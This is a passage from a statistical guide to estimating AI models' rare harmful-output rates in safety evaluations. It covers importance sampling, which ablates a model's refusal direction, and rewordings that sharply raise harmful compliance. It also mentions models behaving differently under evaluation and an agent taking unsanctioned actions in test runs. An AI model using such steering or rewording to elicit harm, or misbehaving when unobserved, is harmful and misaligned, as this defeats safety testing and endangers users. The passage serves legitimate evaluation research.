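| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.401 |

Smoothing is reasonable for one item, but it distorts the sum over many items. With 100 draws per item, the raw estimates for the invented suite add up to 9.32 on average, with a standard error of 0.25. The smoothed estimates add up to 10.2 on average, which is more than three standard errors too high. Two thirds of the excess comes from the 120 safest items, whose average estimate rises from 0.001 to about 0.006.

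### Two hundred items and no failures

The distortion is worst when nothing fails at all. Suppose a model passes all 100 draws on each of 200 items, which makes 20,000 acceptable responses. An evaluator could report any of four totals:

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw estimates | 200 × 0/100 | 0 |
| Sum of Jeffreys means | 200 × 0.5/101 | 0.99 |
| Sum of one-sided 95% upper limits | 200 × 0.0295 | 5.9 |
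| Joint 95% upper limit on the sum | −ln(0.05)/100 | 0.030 |

The joint limit comes from the probability of seeing no failure anywhere. If failures are independent, that probability is

P(no failure) = Π (1 − p_i)^100

Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the product of the (1 − p_i)^100 terms is at most e^(−100λ), where λ is the sum of the p_i, or the expected failure count. If λ were above 0.030, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. This bound depends only on the sum of the probabilities. It amounts to the rule of three for whole runs, since 100 draws on every item are 100 complete runs of the suite. It also limits every item's probability at once, because no single p_i can exceed the sum.

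The raw total of 0 is an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't show how far off it might be.

The expected count of 0.99 comes from considering each item separately and assuming, before the test, that a failure probability near 1 is as plausible as one near 0. That prior implies 100 expected failures per run. It gives any one item a 5.6% chance of passing all 100 draws, and all 200 items together a chance of about 1 in 10^250. When a prior makes the actual result that improbable, the evaluator should abandon it. The 0.99 also conflicts with the data directly, because if it were correct, the probability of 100 clean runs would be at most 1 in 10^43. The mistake is to add half a failure to each of the 200 items. Adding it once, to the suite as a whole, gives 0.5/100, or 0.005 expected failures per run. Evaluators can also learn a more suitable prior from the results on other items.

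The upper limit of 0.0295 on an item's failure probability is right for an evaluator who cares about one item, chosen in advance. Adding up 200 such limits to get 5.9 assumes that every item's failure probability is at its limit. If failures were independent, the chance of a clean result would then be 1 in 10^260. But 5.9 is the correct limit if failures may be completely dependent. Suppose a single cause, when present, makes all 200 items fail in the same run. A hundred clean runs then show only that the cause is present in less than 2.95% of runs, so the expected count could be as high as 200 × 0.0295 = 5.9.

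For items sent in separate conversations under fixed conditions, the evaluator can report an expected count below 0.030 under those conditions. If something the items share changes from run to run, such as the version of an attack, the safe limit is 5.9. The joint limit depends on the item with the fewest draws. If one of the 200 items had only 10 draws, all passes, the joint limit would rise to 0.26.

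### Ten thousand draws per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled far more responses per request than most safety evaluations do. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they collected one greedy response and 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 from each model, or about 3 million responses per model. A small language model trained for the purpose scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

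| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few draws, but to more requests after 1,000 draws per request.

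These percentages count requests that fail at least once, so they are a poor guide to the expected failure count. If each of the 313 requests had a failure probability of 0.0001, about 63% would produce a harmful response within 10,000 draws, which is almost Qwen2.5-7B's figure. The expected count for one run of the suite would be only 0.03. The reversal between Llama and Qwen shows that Llama had small but measurable failure probabilities on more requests, which matters for someone who can ask thousands of times. It doesn't show that Llama fails more often per draw.

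Grader mistakes also accumulate over so many draws. A grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests that the model never fails. The grader must have been more reliable than that on Olmo-3-7B, because 82% of requests produced no harmful verdict. It may have made more mistakes on models whose refusals discuss the topic at length, so the highest percentages could be somewhat too high.

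### Importance sampling

Taking ten thousand draws per item uses too much compute for routine use, and even that many are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million reliably. Importance sampling needs fewer draws because it samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

Suppose the original model shows some behaviour with probability 0.0001, and an altered model shows it in 20% of draws. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

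1. Draw 1,000 responses from the altered model. About 200 of them show the behaviour.
2. For each of these, compute its probability under the original model and under the altered model, by multiplying the token probabilities.
3. Divide the original model's probability by the altered model's. The ratio is the response's weight. If the alteration raised the probability of every such response equally, each weight is 0.0001/0.20 = 0.0005.
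4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of draws: 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.0001.

The result is right on average because the weights undo the alteration exactly. Write P(x) for the original model's probability of response x, Q(x) for the altered model's, and h(x) = 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The sum on the right averages weight times failure over draws from the altered model. In this toy case, 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 6% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million draws to reach the same precision.

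Real savings are much smaller because real weights vary. Suppose half of the original model's failure probability comes from responses that open with a disclaimer and half from blunt ones. The altered model produces failures with a disclaimer in 19.9% of draws and blunt failures in only 0.1%. A failure with a disclaimer then has a weight of about 0.00025, and a blunt one has a weight of 0.05, so the estimate's accuracy depends on a handful of blunt responses. In 37% of batches of 1,000 draws, no blunt failure appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. If two appear, it is about 0.00015.

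### Building the altered model

The altered model should therefore fail often, and in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues start from the finding that much of a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to one direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They find a candidate for this direction by taking the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. Partly removing this direction from the activations as the model runs makes the model more likely to comply.

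To bring this unsafe model closer to the original, they can mix its token probabilities with the original's at every step, use it for only the first few tokens and generate the rest with the original, or do both. Switching to the original keeps the weights from varying too much, because both models then assign the same token probabilities and the ratio stops changing. To choose the settings, they try random combinations on a tenth of the requests and look for the combination that gives the most probability to the failures the original model is most likely to produce. They then use the same altered model for every request.

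The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary draws while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 with 500 draws. It also worked on two sets of 20 harmless questions worded to encourage a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most where such responses were rarest.

The comparison behind this saving left out requests that had no harmful response in 10,000 draws, because they gave no reference figure to compare with. The reference figures for the rarest failures it did cover were rough. For example, ten failures in 10,000 draws give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too small to check by ordinary sampling.

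The evaluator needs the model's weights to steer the model and compute its response probabilities, so an outsider who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use this method.

When the failure probability is small, grader errors can make the estimate many times too high. In the toy case, acceptable responses have a weight of about 1.25, so one false alarm in 1,000 draws adds 0.00125 to the estimate of a probability whose true value is 0.0001. False alarms also affect ordinary sampling, but evaluators usually use importance sampling to estimate probabilities small enough for these errors to matter.

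The most serious limit is that the estimate misses failures the altered model never produces. If the altered model never gave a blunt answer in the example above, the estimate would settle at 0.00005 however many draws the evaluator took, and the sample would not show that half the failure probability was missing. Mixing in the original model keeps every response possible in theory, but a response can still be so rare in the mixture that it never appears in 1,000 draws.

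### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much a request's wording matters. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 plain rewordings of each request, without telling it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological risks, which left 309.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimates for the original wording and the most harmful rewording were:

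| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that happen to be too high, so the researchers checked with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, but the worst of 25 wordings overstates the effect of a typical rewording.

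For an evaluator who defines p_i as an average over wordings, variation between wordings matters more than precision on any one of them. If users chose the 25 rewordings equally often, the one with a failure probability of 0.28 would by itself bring Llama's average for the xenophobia request to at least 0.011, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator interested in ordinary users will learn more from 100 draws spread over many wordings than from 10,000 draws of one. The researchers also used these estimates to forecast the worst failure probability among requests they had set aside.

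### Copying the promising partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every token from the original model rather than an altered one, but devotes more of its sampling to partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few tokens. Ninety-eight have begun to refuse and two have not. The method keeps 50 of the refusals and copies the other two responses until there are 50 of those as well. Each group keeps its original total weight, so the 50 refusals share 0.98 and the 50 copies share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. The model then continues all 100 responses, and the copies diverge because it picks tokens at random. If 5 of the copies end in failure and none of the refusals do, the estimated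 probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. In practice, the method pauses and regroups several times.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the partial responses, though poor grouping makes it noisier. They group mainly by the model's internal activations, so this method too needs access to the model. If the evaluator later changes the definition of failure, the same responses still give an unbiased estimate. This is an advantage over importance sampling, where a model altered to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a third approach, a random walk through possible responses that favours those a grader scores highly. Its experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model, so the approach's value for safety testing is still unclear.

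### Estimates of exactly zero

All these methods return zero unless they find at least one failure. Researchers at ARC, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, point out that finding one can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to calculate. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is hopeless, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability of each one.

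ARC therefore compared importance sampling with methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimate the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. Importance sampling was more accurate overall. The problem differed from estimating p_i, because the model was deterministic and the inputs were random. The models also had only one to four layers, and a failure was defined as the model producing a particular next token, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

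Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and stressed that importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens. ARC's main distribution-fitting method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They found that the best method depends on how serious underestimates are compared with overestimates. A new method they proposed, which searches the activations in stages, did better in most cases when both errors counted about equally. ARC's method could do better when underestimates were much more serious.

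An evaluator who only wants the expected count can often ignore this problem. In the invented suite, the 120 safest items contribute 0.12 of the 9.32 expected failures, so doubling or halving their probabilities barely changes the total. Precision matters if the evaluator will later multiply those probabilities by millions of uses, or if a single failure would be a disaster.

### Extrapolating from a model in which the failure is common

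Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate a trend instead of using weights. They blend the scores that Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed give each possible next token. A parameter α sets the blend, from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is fairly common. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

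For instance, if the blended model complies in 10% of draws at α = 0.7, in 1% at 0.8 and in 0.1% at 0.9, the line predicts 0.01% for the original model. Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the measured rate at 0.9 were twice as high, at 0.2%, the prediction would be 2.5 times as high, at 0.025%.

The method was tested on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. It had to distinguish requests that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 draws from those that produced none. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer draws.

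That figure measures ranking: it is the chance that a request that eventually failed gets a higher estimate than one that did not. If every estimate were ten times too high, the figure would be the same, but the expected failure count would be ten times too high. The method also beat importance sampling in their test, but their version drew from the fully unsafe copy, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. It is still unclear which method would do better if both were well tuned.

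For an expected count, importance sampling is better justified than extrapolation because its estimates are right on average, provided that the altered model can produce every failure. Extrapolation has no such guarantee, since it relies on a straight line that Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. It is well suited to choosing which of several thousand clean items to sample further.

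### The number of draws before the first failure

An evaluator can also express an item's risk as a waiting time. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define T as the number of draws up to and including the first unsafe response. If draws are independent and p_i is constant, T is 1/p_i on average, and

P(T ≥ t) = (1 − p_i)^(t − 1)

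A 90% lower bound is the largest t for which this probability is at least 0.9. In the invented suite, the bound is 106 draws for an item with a failure probability of 0.001, 6 draws at 0.02 and 1 draw at 0.40. Unlike a single p_i, T still makes sense when each attempt depends on the previous ones, as when an attacker keeps revising a prompt.

Davidov and colleagues predict such bounds from the text of a prompt. They sample 500 responses to each of many training prompts and fit a model that predicts T. These predictions can be wrong, so they also sample responses to a separate set of prompts and check how often the first unsafe response comes earlier than predicted. They then adjust the bounds until this happens for about 10% of prompts. The calibrated model can predict a bound for a new prompt without sampling any responses to it.

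They tested this on nearly 100,000 half-finished sentences. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions in total, and an automatic classifier flagged the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget they tried.

The guarantee is an average over prompts, which limits its use in a safety suite. In the invented suite, a bound that was correct for the 180 safer items and wrong for all 20 dangerous ones would still be right 90% of the time. For the same reason, Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not carry over to a group of prompts chosen for their high or low bounds. They also have to fix the maximum number of draws for each calibration prompt before seeing any responses. Since a lower bound on T is not an estimate of p_i, adding up the reciprocals of the bounds does not give an expected failure count.

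### When to stop sampling an item

The rule for deciding when to stop drawing from an item can bias the estimate of its failure probability, p. If an evaluator stops at the first failure, on draw T, the raw estimate is 1/T, and its average is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), which is always greater than p. For an item with a failure probability of 0.02, the average is 0.08. Across the invented suite, this rule would give an average total of 17.8 instead of 9.32. Stopping at the second failure, on draw N, and using 1/(N − 1) gives an unbiased estimate, but items that rarely fail will need a great many draws.

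*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise enough. After each batch of responses, the tool computes a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and stops if the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05. It applies a similar rule to whole groups of items. In nine tests with about 200 items and 10 planned responses per item, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the responses, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

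Those tests concern average scores on writing and knowledge tasks, and rare failures need more care. The interval narrows quickly when the estimated rate is near zero. About 58 draws without a failure bring it below 0.05, but an item that fails 2% of the time has a 31% chance of passing all 58. To guard against this, the tool treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%, which raises the requirement to about 290 draws without a failure. The same item would have only a 0.3% chance of passing all of those.

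However, Pilditch designed the safeguard to catch rare successes on hard tasks, so it applies only when the score is close to 0. If a safety evaluator scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the scores will be close to 1 and the safeguard will never apply. Scoring failures as 1 solves this. The tool's model for groups also cannot give any item a rate below about 0.0025, so its expected count for the 120 safest items in the invented suite would be at least 0.30, when the true value is 0.12.

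For a fixed number of draws, the standard error of the sum is smallest when each item's share is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), rather than chosen to make every interval equally narrow. With 20,000 draws, the invented suite would get about 29 for each of the safest items, 127 for each of the middle ones and 446 for each of the worst. The standard error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, which would otherwise take two and a half times as many draws. The evaluator doesn't know the p_i in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a small first batch, use those estimates to set the number of draws for each item, and compute the total from new draws only. This allocation gives a weaker conclusion about the safest items, since 29 draws on each without a failure would limit their combined expected count only to 0.10, compared with 0.030 after 100.

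## Borrowing information from other items and models

Repeated sampling works when draws are cheap, but tests of AI agents are often expensive. Solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a post introducing a statistical method of that name. An evaluator may then have ten draws for an item, or one, or none, and has to estimate its failure probability using results from similar items or from other models on the same item. This helps a great deal if the items or models really are similar. If they aren't, the estimated total can be wrong by a large factor with no sign of it in the data.

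### The beta-binomial model

Take a group of items that the evaluator has no reason to tell apart in advance. The beta-binomial model treats each p_i as a random pick from one beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). Given p_i, the number of failures in n independent draws is binomial. After k failures in n draws, the estimate for the item is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior therefore acts like a + b extra draws, of which a are failures. For example, Beta(0.2, 3.8) has a mean of 0.05 and the weight of four draws. It describes a group in which about a third of the items have failure probabilities below 0.001 and a few fail often.

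| Result | Raw estimate | Beta-binomial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No draws yet | None | 0.05 |
| 0 failures in 20 draws | 0 | 0.2/24 = 0.008 |
| 3 failures in 20 draws | 0.15 | 3.2/24 = 0.133 |
| 20 failures in 20 draws | 1 | 20.2/24 = 0.842 |

Each estimate is a weighted average of the item's raw rate and the group mean. With 20 draws, the raw rate gets 20/24 of the weight and the group mean gets the rest. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage, and it moves extreme results furthest. Jeffreys smoothing is the same formula with a = b = 0.5, so it pulls every item towards a failure rate of one half.

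The total follows the same rule. With 20 draws on each item of the invented suite, the shrunken estimates add up on average to 5/6 of 9.32 plus 1/6 of 200 × 0.05, or 9.43. Jeffreys smoothing would give 13.6. But the shrunken total is nearly correct because errors in the item estimates cancel.

| Number of items | True expected failures | Average total after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
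| 60 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 6.83 |
| **200** | **9.32** | **9.43** |

Shrinkage has moved more than one expected failure from the dangerous items to the safe ones. This doesn't matter if the evaluator reports only the total, but it does if the 120 safest items concern the most serious harms and the evaluator later weights them by severity, because their share of the expected failures is now nine times too high.

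The evaluator usually has to estimate a and b from the suite itself, by choosing the values that maximize the joint probability of the observed counts on all items. For one item, the probability of k failures in n draws is C(n, k) B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. If the model has never failed any item in the group, the best-fitting distribution puts every p_i at zero, and the evaluator has to use the upper limits from the previous section instead.

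### Five draws per task

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) modelled the distribution of the p_i as a mixture of up to four beta distributions. Using 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 recorded draws per task, they fitted the mixture to a few of those draws and compared its predictions with estimates from all 80. They measured successes on mathematics and science questions, but the arithmetic is the same for failures.

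The figures below are for five draws per task and a horizon of 60 attempts. Each is the average of the errors on two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. The direct method puts each task's raw rate into the formulas.

| Tasks | Tasks per benchmark | Error of direct method (points) | Error of mixture (points) |
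|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 20 models | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Mathematics, 4 models | 30 to 53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Science, 4 models | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The direct method errs because it assigns zero probability of success to any task with no successes in five draws. The same problem arises in the invented suite, where about 32 items fail at least once in ten attempts, but raw rates from five draws per item give an estimate of 23.6 on average. A single beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the 200 probabilities gives 36, which is too high but closer.

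The beta mixture does not help with the plain expected count, because the raw average is already unbiased for a single attempt. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates whenever the number of draws is at least the number of attempts of interest. The mixture is for evaluators who want to know what would happen over 60 attempts but can run only five. Five draws cannot identify more than two beta components, which limits how much detail the mixture can recover.

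### A scale for models and a scale for items

A beta distribution pools items but ignores other models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses both. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m fails item i is

p_mi = 1/(1 + e^(s_i(θ_m − d_i)))

Here θ_m is roughly how safe model m is. The difficulty d_i is the value of θ at which a model fails item i half the time, and the discrimination s_i sets how sharply the failure probability falls as θ rises past that point.

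Suppose every s_i is 1 and the three kinds of item in the invented suite have difficulties of −3.9, −0.9 and 2.6, estimated from earlier models. A model with θ = 3 then has failure probabilities of about 0.001, 0.02 and 0.40. If a new model fails the 20 worst items only 20% of the time, its θ is about 4, and the formula gives the other 180 probabilities without any draws on those items. The expected count falls to about 4.4.

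Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks with 192 models, using one response per model and item at temperature zero. They repeatedly set aside a quarter of the models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and predicted the held-out models' full benchmark scores from a few items, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers. With about ten items, the method's errors on three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, were 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items. At 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. So the method is worth using when items are very expensive to run, but an evaluator who can run 50 may as well pick them at random.

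With so few models, the estimates of the item parameters are unreliable. When the models were split into halves, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Putting priors on the parameters raised that share to 68%.

Item response theory can also correct for an uneven choice of items, as when one agent has run only the cheap tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated security products, with a poor one facing only easy attacks and the best one facing mostly hard attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while item response theory recovered the order exactly. Because Kang generated the data from the same formula that item response theory uses, the simulation shows how the correction works but not how often real systems behave this way.

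### Mixed regression models

If all discriminations are 1, the formula becomes ln(p_mi/(1 − p_mi)) = d_i − θ_m. This is a regression, so an evaluator can add terms for the language, the attack template or the amount of reasoning. A mixed model treats some effects, typically the item difficulties, as random picks from a normal distribution. The estimated difficulty of an item with few draws then moves towards the average, as a beta-binomial estimate moves towards the group mean.

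*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) applied such models to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The report shows how the mixed model compares with averaging on GPQA-Diamond. For the wider population of questions, the mixed model's estimates were close to the simple averages, but its confidence intervals were the narrowest. Simple averages had the widest intervals, and averages that used repeated draws fell in between. For the fixed set of questions, the usual intervals around a simple average were much too wide.

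A mixed model won't change the expected count much when every item has plenty of data. It can make the estimate more precise, but only if its assumptions roughly hold. It also separates variation between items from variation within them. For example, several models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to the same question varied less on the table task. On that task, more draws per question would add little information, so new questions would be more useful.

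### HiBayES and agent tasks

The UK AI Security Institute's version extends the hierarchy down to individual items. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) share information across items within a benchmark, benchmarks within a domain, and domains within a model, with priors on every level. They first fitted results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks (1,257 items) and two reasoning benchmarks (6,768 items). Estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw averages.

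They report that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than their own intervals and therefore overconfident. But they compare standard errors with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide even when the method is the same. An ordinary 95% interval for 47% of 1,257 items runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs from 44% to 49%. The two methods hardly differ for either domain on this data set.

They do differ on the overall score. The hierarchical model puts it at roughly 65%, about halfway between the two domains, while the raw average is 78% because most of the items test reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues regard the raw average as an overestimate, which is fair if coding and reasoning should count equally. For an expected count on these 8,025 items, however, the raw average is right. It implies about 1,750 wrong answers, while the hierarchical score would imply about 2,800.

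The evidence for the method is stronger on agent tasks. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, about ten times each at various reasoning settings. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A regression with a beta-binomial distribution had better estimated predictive accuracy than an otherwise identical one with a plain binomial.

This all-or-nothing pattern affects how informative one draw is. Under Beta(0.2, 0.2), which is concentrated near 0 and 1, one failure in one draw raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.86. Under Beta(0.2, 3.8), the same result raises the estimate only from 0.05 to 0.24. So on tasks like GAIA's, an evaluator with money for 100 draws should probably run 100 tasks once each. But it would be risky to assume that misbehaviour follows the same pattern as competence. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident,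 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the same challenge, so one clean run would have been poor evidence of good behaviour.

### Forecasts for items nobody has run

For a new item, the evaluator has neither draws nor results from older models. A person who knows the subject, or a language model that reads the item, can still state a probability of failure. This probability is a degree of belief, and the evaluator can add it to the total like any other.

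The recent evidence on human judgement is indirect and discouraging. GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled their questions by difficulty, from hard undergraduate to expert level. NIST found only a weak relationship between these labels and the difficulties it estimated from the 22 models, and the median difficulty was almost the same for all three labels. Models may find different questions hard than people do, or the labels may not match what people find hard either. Expertise in a subject does not seem to be enough to predict which questions models will fail, although the question writers were not trying to predict this, and someone who has watched many models fail might do better.

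A language model might be better at predicting where other language models fail, but its forecasts should be tested before they are trusted. The evidence is stronger for predictors fitted to actual results. Tironi and colleagues compared two versions of an item response method that predicts how a model's accuracy varies across prompt templates. The version that also used information such as text embeddings was more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons. The text of a prompt evidently helps with prediction, although a predictor trained on thousands of outcomes has an advantage over an unaided opinion.

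An evaluator can correct a forecast total by running a random subset of the items. Suppose the forecast failure probabilities for 200 agent tasks add up to 15, and the evaluator runs 40 tasks picked at random, once each. The forecasts for those 40 add up to 3, but only 2 runs fail. The forecasts were too high by an average of 0.025 per task, so the corrected total is 15 − 200 × 0.025 = 10. This correction is right on average however poor the forecasts are, but its standard error is about 7 here, and only more runs or better forecasts will reduce that.

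### Items that are not interchangeable

This pooling assumes that items are exchangeable within their group, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator's expectations would be the same if the items' labels were shuffled. The assumption is most likely to fail when the reason draws are missing is related to how often the items fail. Suppose the 20 worst items in the invented suite are long agent tasks, and the evaluator skips them because of the cost. The other 180 have an average failure probability of 0.0073. If the evaluator assigns that average to the 20 skipped items, they add 0.15 to the expected count instead of the correct 8.00, and the total is 1.47 instead of 9.32.

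Long tasks give an agent more chances to misbehave, so this case is plausible. Evaluators should decide what kinds of items the suite contains, run at least a few of each kind, including the expensive ones, and pool results only within a kind.

### One scale or several

Item response theory in its simplest form also assumes that a single number orders models by safety, which data from safety benchmarks contradict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' estimated abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, whereas a single scale would predict that they do well on both. In a suite that mixes both kinds of item, a model that refuses nearly everything would look safe on the harmful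 requests, so an evaluator using a single scale would expect too few failures on the harmless ones.

Even a single benchmark can need more than one scale. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best single-scale model gave the outcomes that occurred a typical probability of 0.72. A model with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text raised this to 0.77. (Their standard single-scale model did much worse, but an even simpler one beat it, so its poor result probably reflects a bad fit more than the lack of extra scales.)

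Copyright items differed most from the others, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on whether the model has memorised it. Without them, two scales still predicted better than one, but only slightly. For estimating the expected count on HarmBench, one scale for copyright items and another for everything else would probably give most of the benefit.

### A new model with its own pattern of failures

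Difficulties estimated from old models are useful only if the same items are hard for the new model. Stewart and colleagues checked this across developers by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability. The two groups still differed on 13 items. When they used separate scales for the three kinds of request, only one of these differences remained. This is reassuring for evaluators who use several scales, but it is not conclusive, because the groups are small, models from one developer resemble each other, and the narrower scales may have hidden real differences between developers.

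Results are harder to predict for newer models than for other developers' models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set aside a quarter of their models at random, so a model in the test group could have close relatives among those used to estimate the difficulties. For example, 36 of the 192 models were versions of Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that the same items may not stay informative for future models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), cited by Tironi and colleagues, found that methods for predicting a full score from a few items rarely beat the plain average of a random sample when the new model was stronger than the old ones.

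Training on the suite's items is the extreme case. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 20 worst items of the invented suite until it fails each with probability 0.001, and nothing else changes. The suite's expected failure count falls from 9.32 to 1.34. But an evaluator who runs only those 20 items and applies the item response formula would estimate θ as 9.5 and conclude that the other 180 have an expected count of 0.002, when the true figure is still 1.32.

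*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that such contamination is nearly impossible to detect from a benchmark's overall score.

Results for individual items, which this 2026 position paper recommends that evaluators routinely publish, offer a better chance of detection. Under the item response formula, a model is unlikely to pass very hard items while failing easier ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that measures how improbable a model's pattern of results is, using models instructed to be extra cautious during evaluation. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it flagged at least 90% of runs in which the caution applied to only some items, but 35% of runs in which it applied to all of them. Training on a few items would probably produce a similarly improbable pattern, but training on the whole suite could look much like a real improvement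 in safety.

The more dependable remedy is to keep some items away from developers. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, for this reason, NIST's new testing programme uses data sets that developers cannot see. An evaluator with a public suite can write fresh items of the same kinds and run both sets. If the model fails the fresh items much more often, the item difficulties estimated from older models no longer apply to the public items, and the evaluator should estimate failure probabilities separately for the two sets.

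## Correcting the count for grader errors

The estimates so far have mostly relied on the grader's verdicts being correct. But counting verdicts estimates the probability that the grader flags a response, which is not the same as the probability that the response is a failure, because the grader flags some acceptable responses and misses some failures.

Sensitivity is the probability that the grader flags a response that is a failure. Specificity is the probability that it passes a response that is not. Suppose the grader for the invented suite has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. It then flags a draw from item i with probability

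0.90 × p_i + 0.03 × (1 − p_i)

| Number of items | p_i for each | Expected failures | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 3.70 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 2.84 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 7.56 |
| **200** | | **9.32** | **14.11** |

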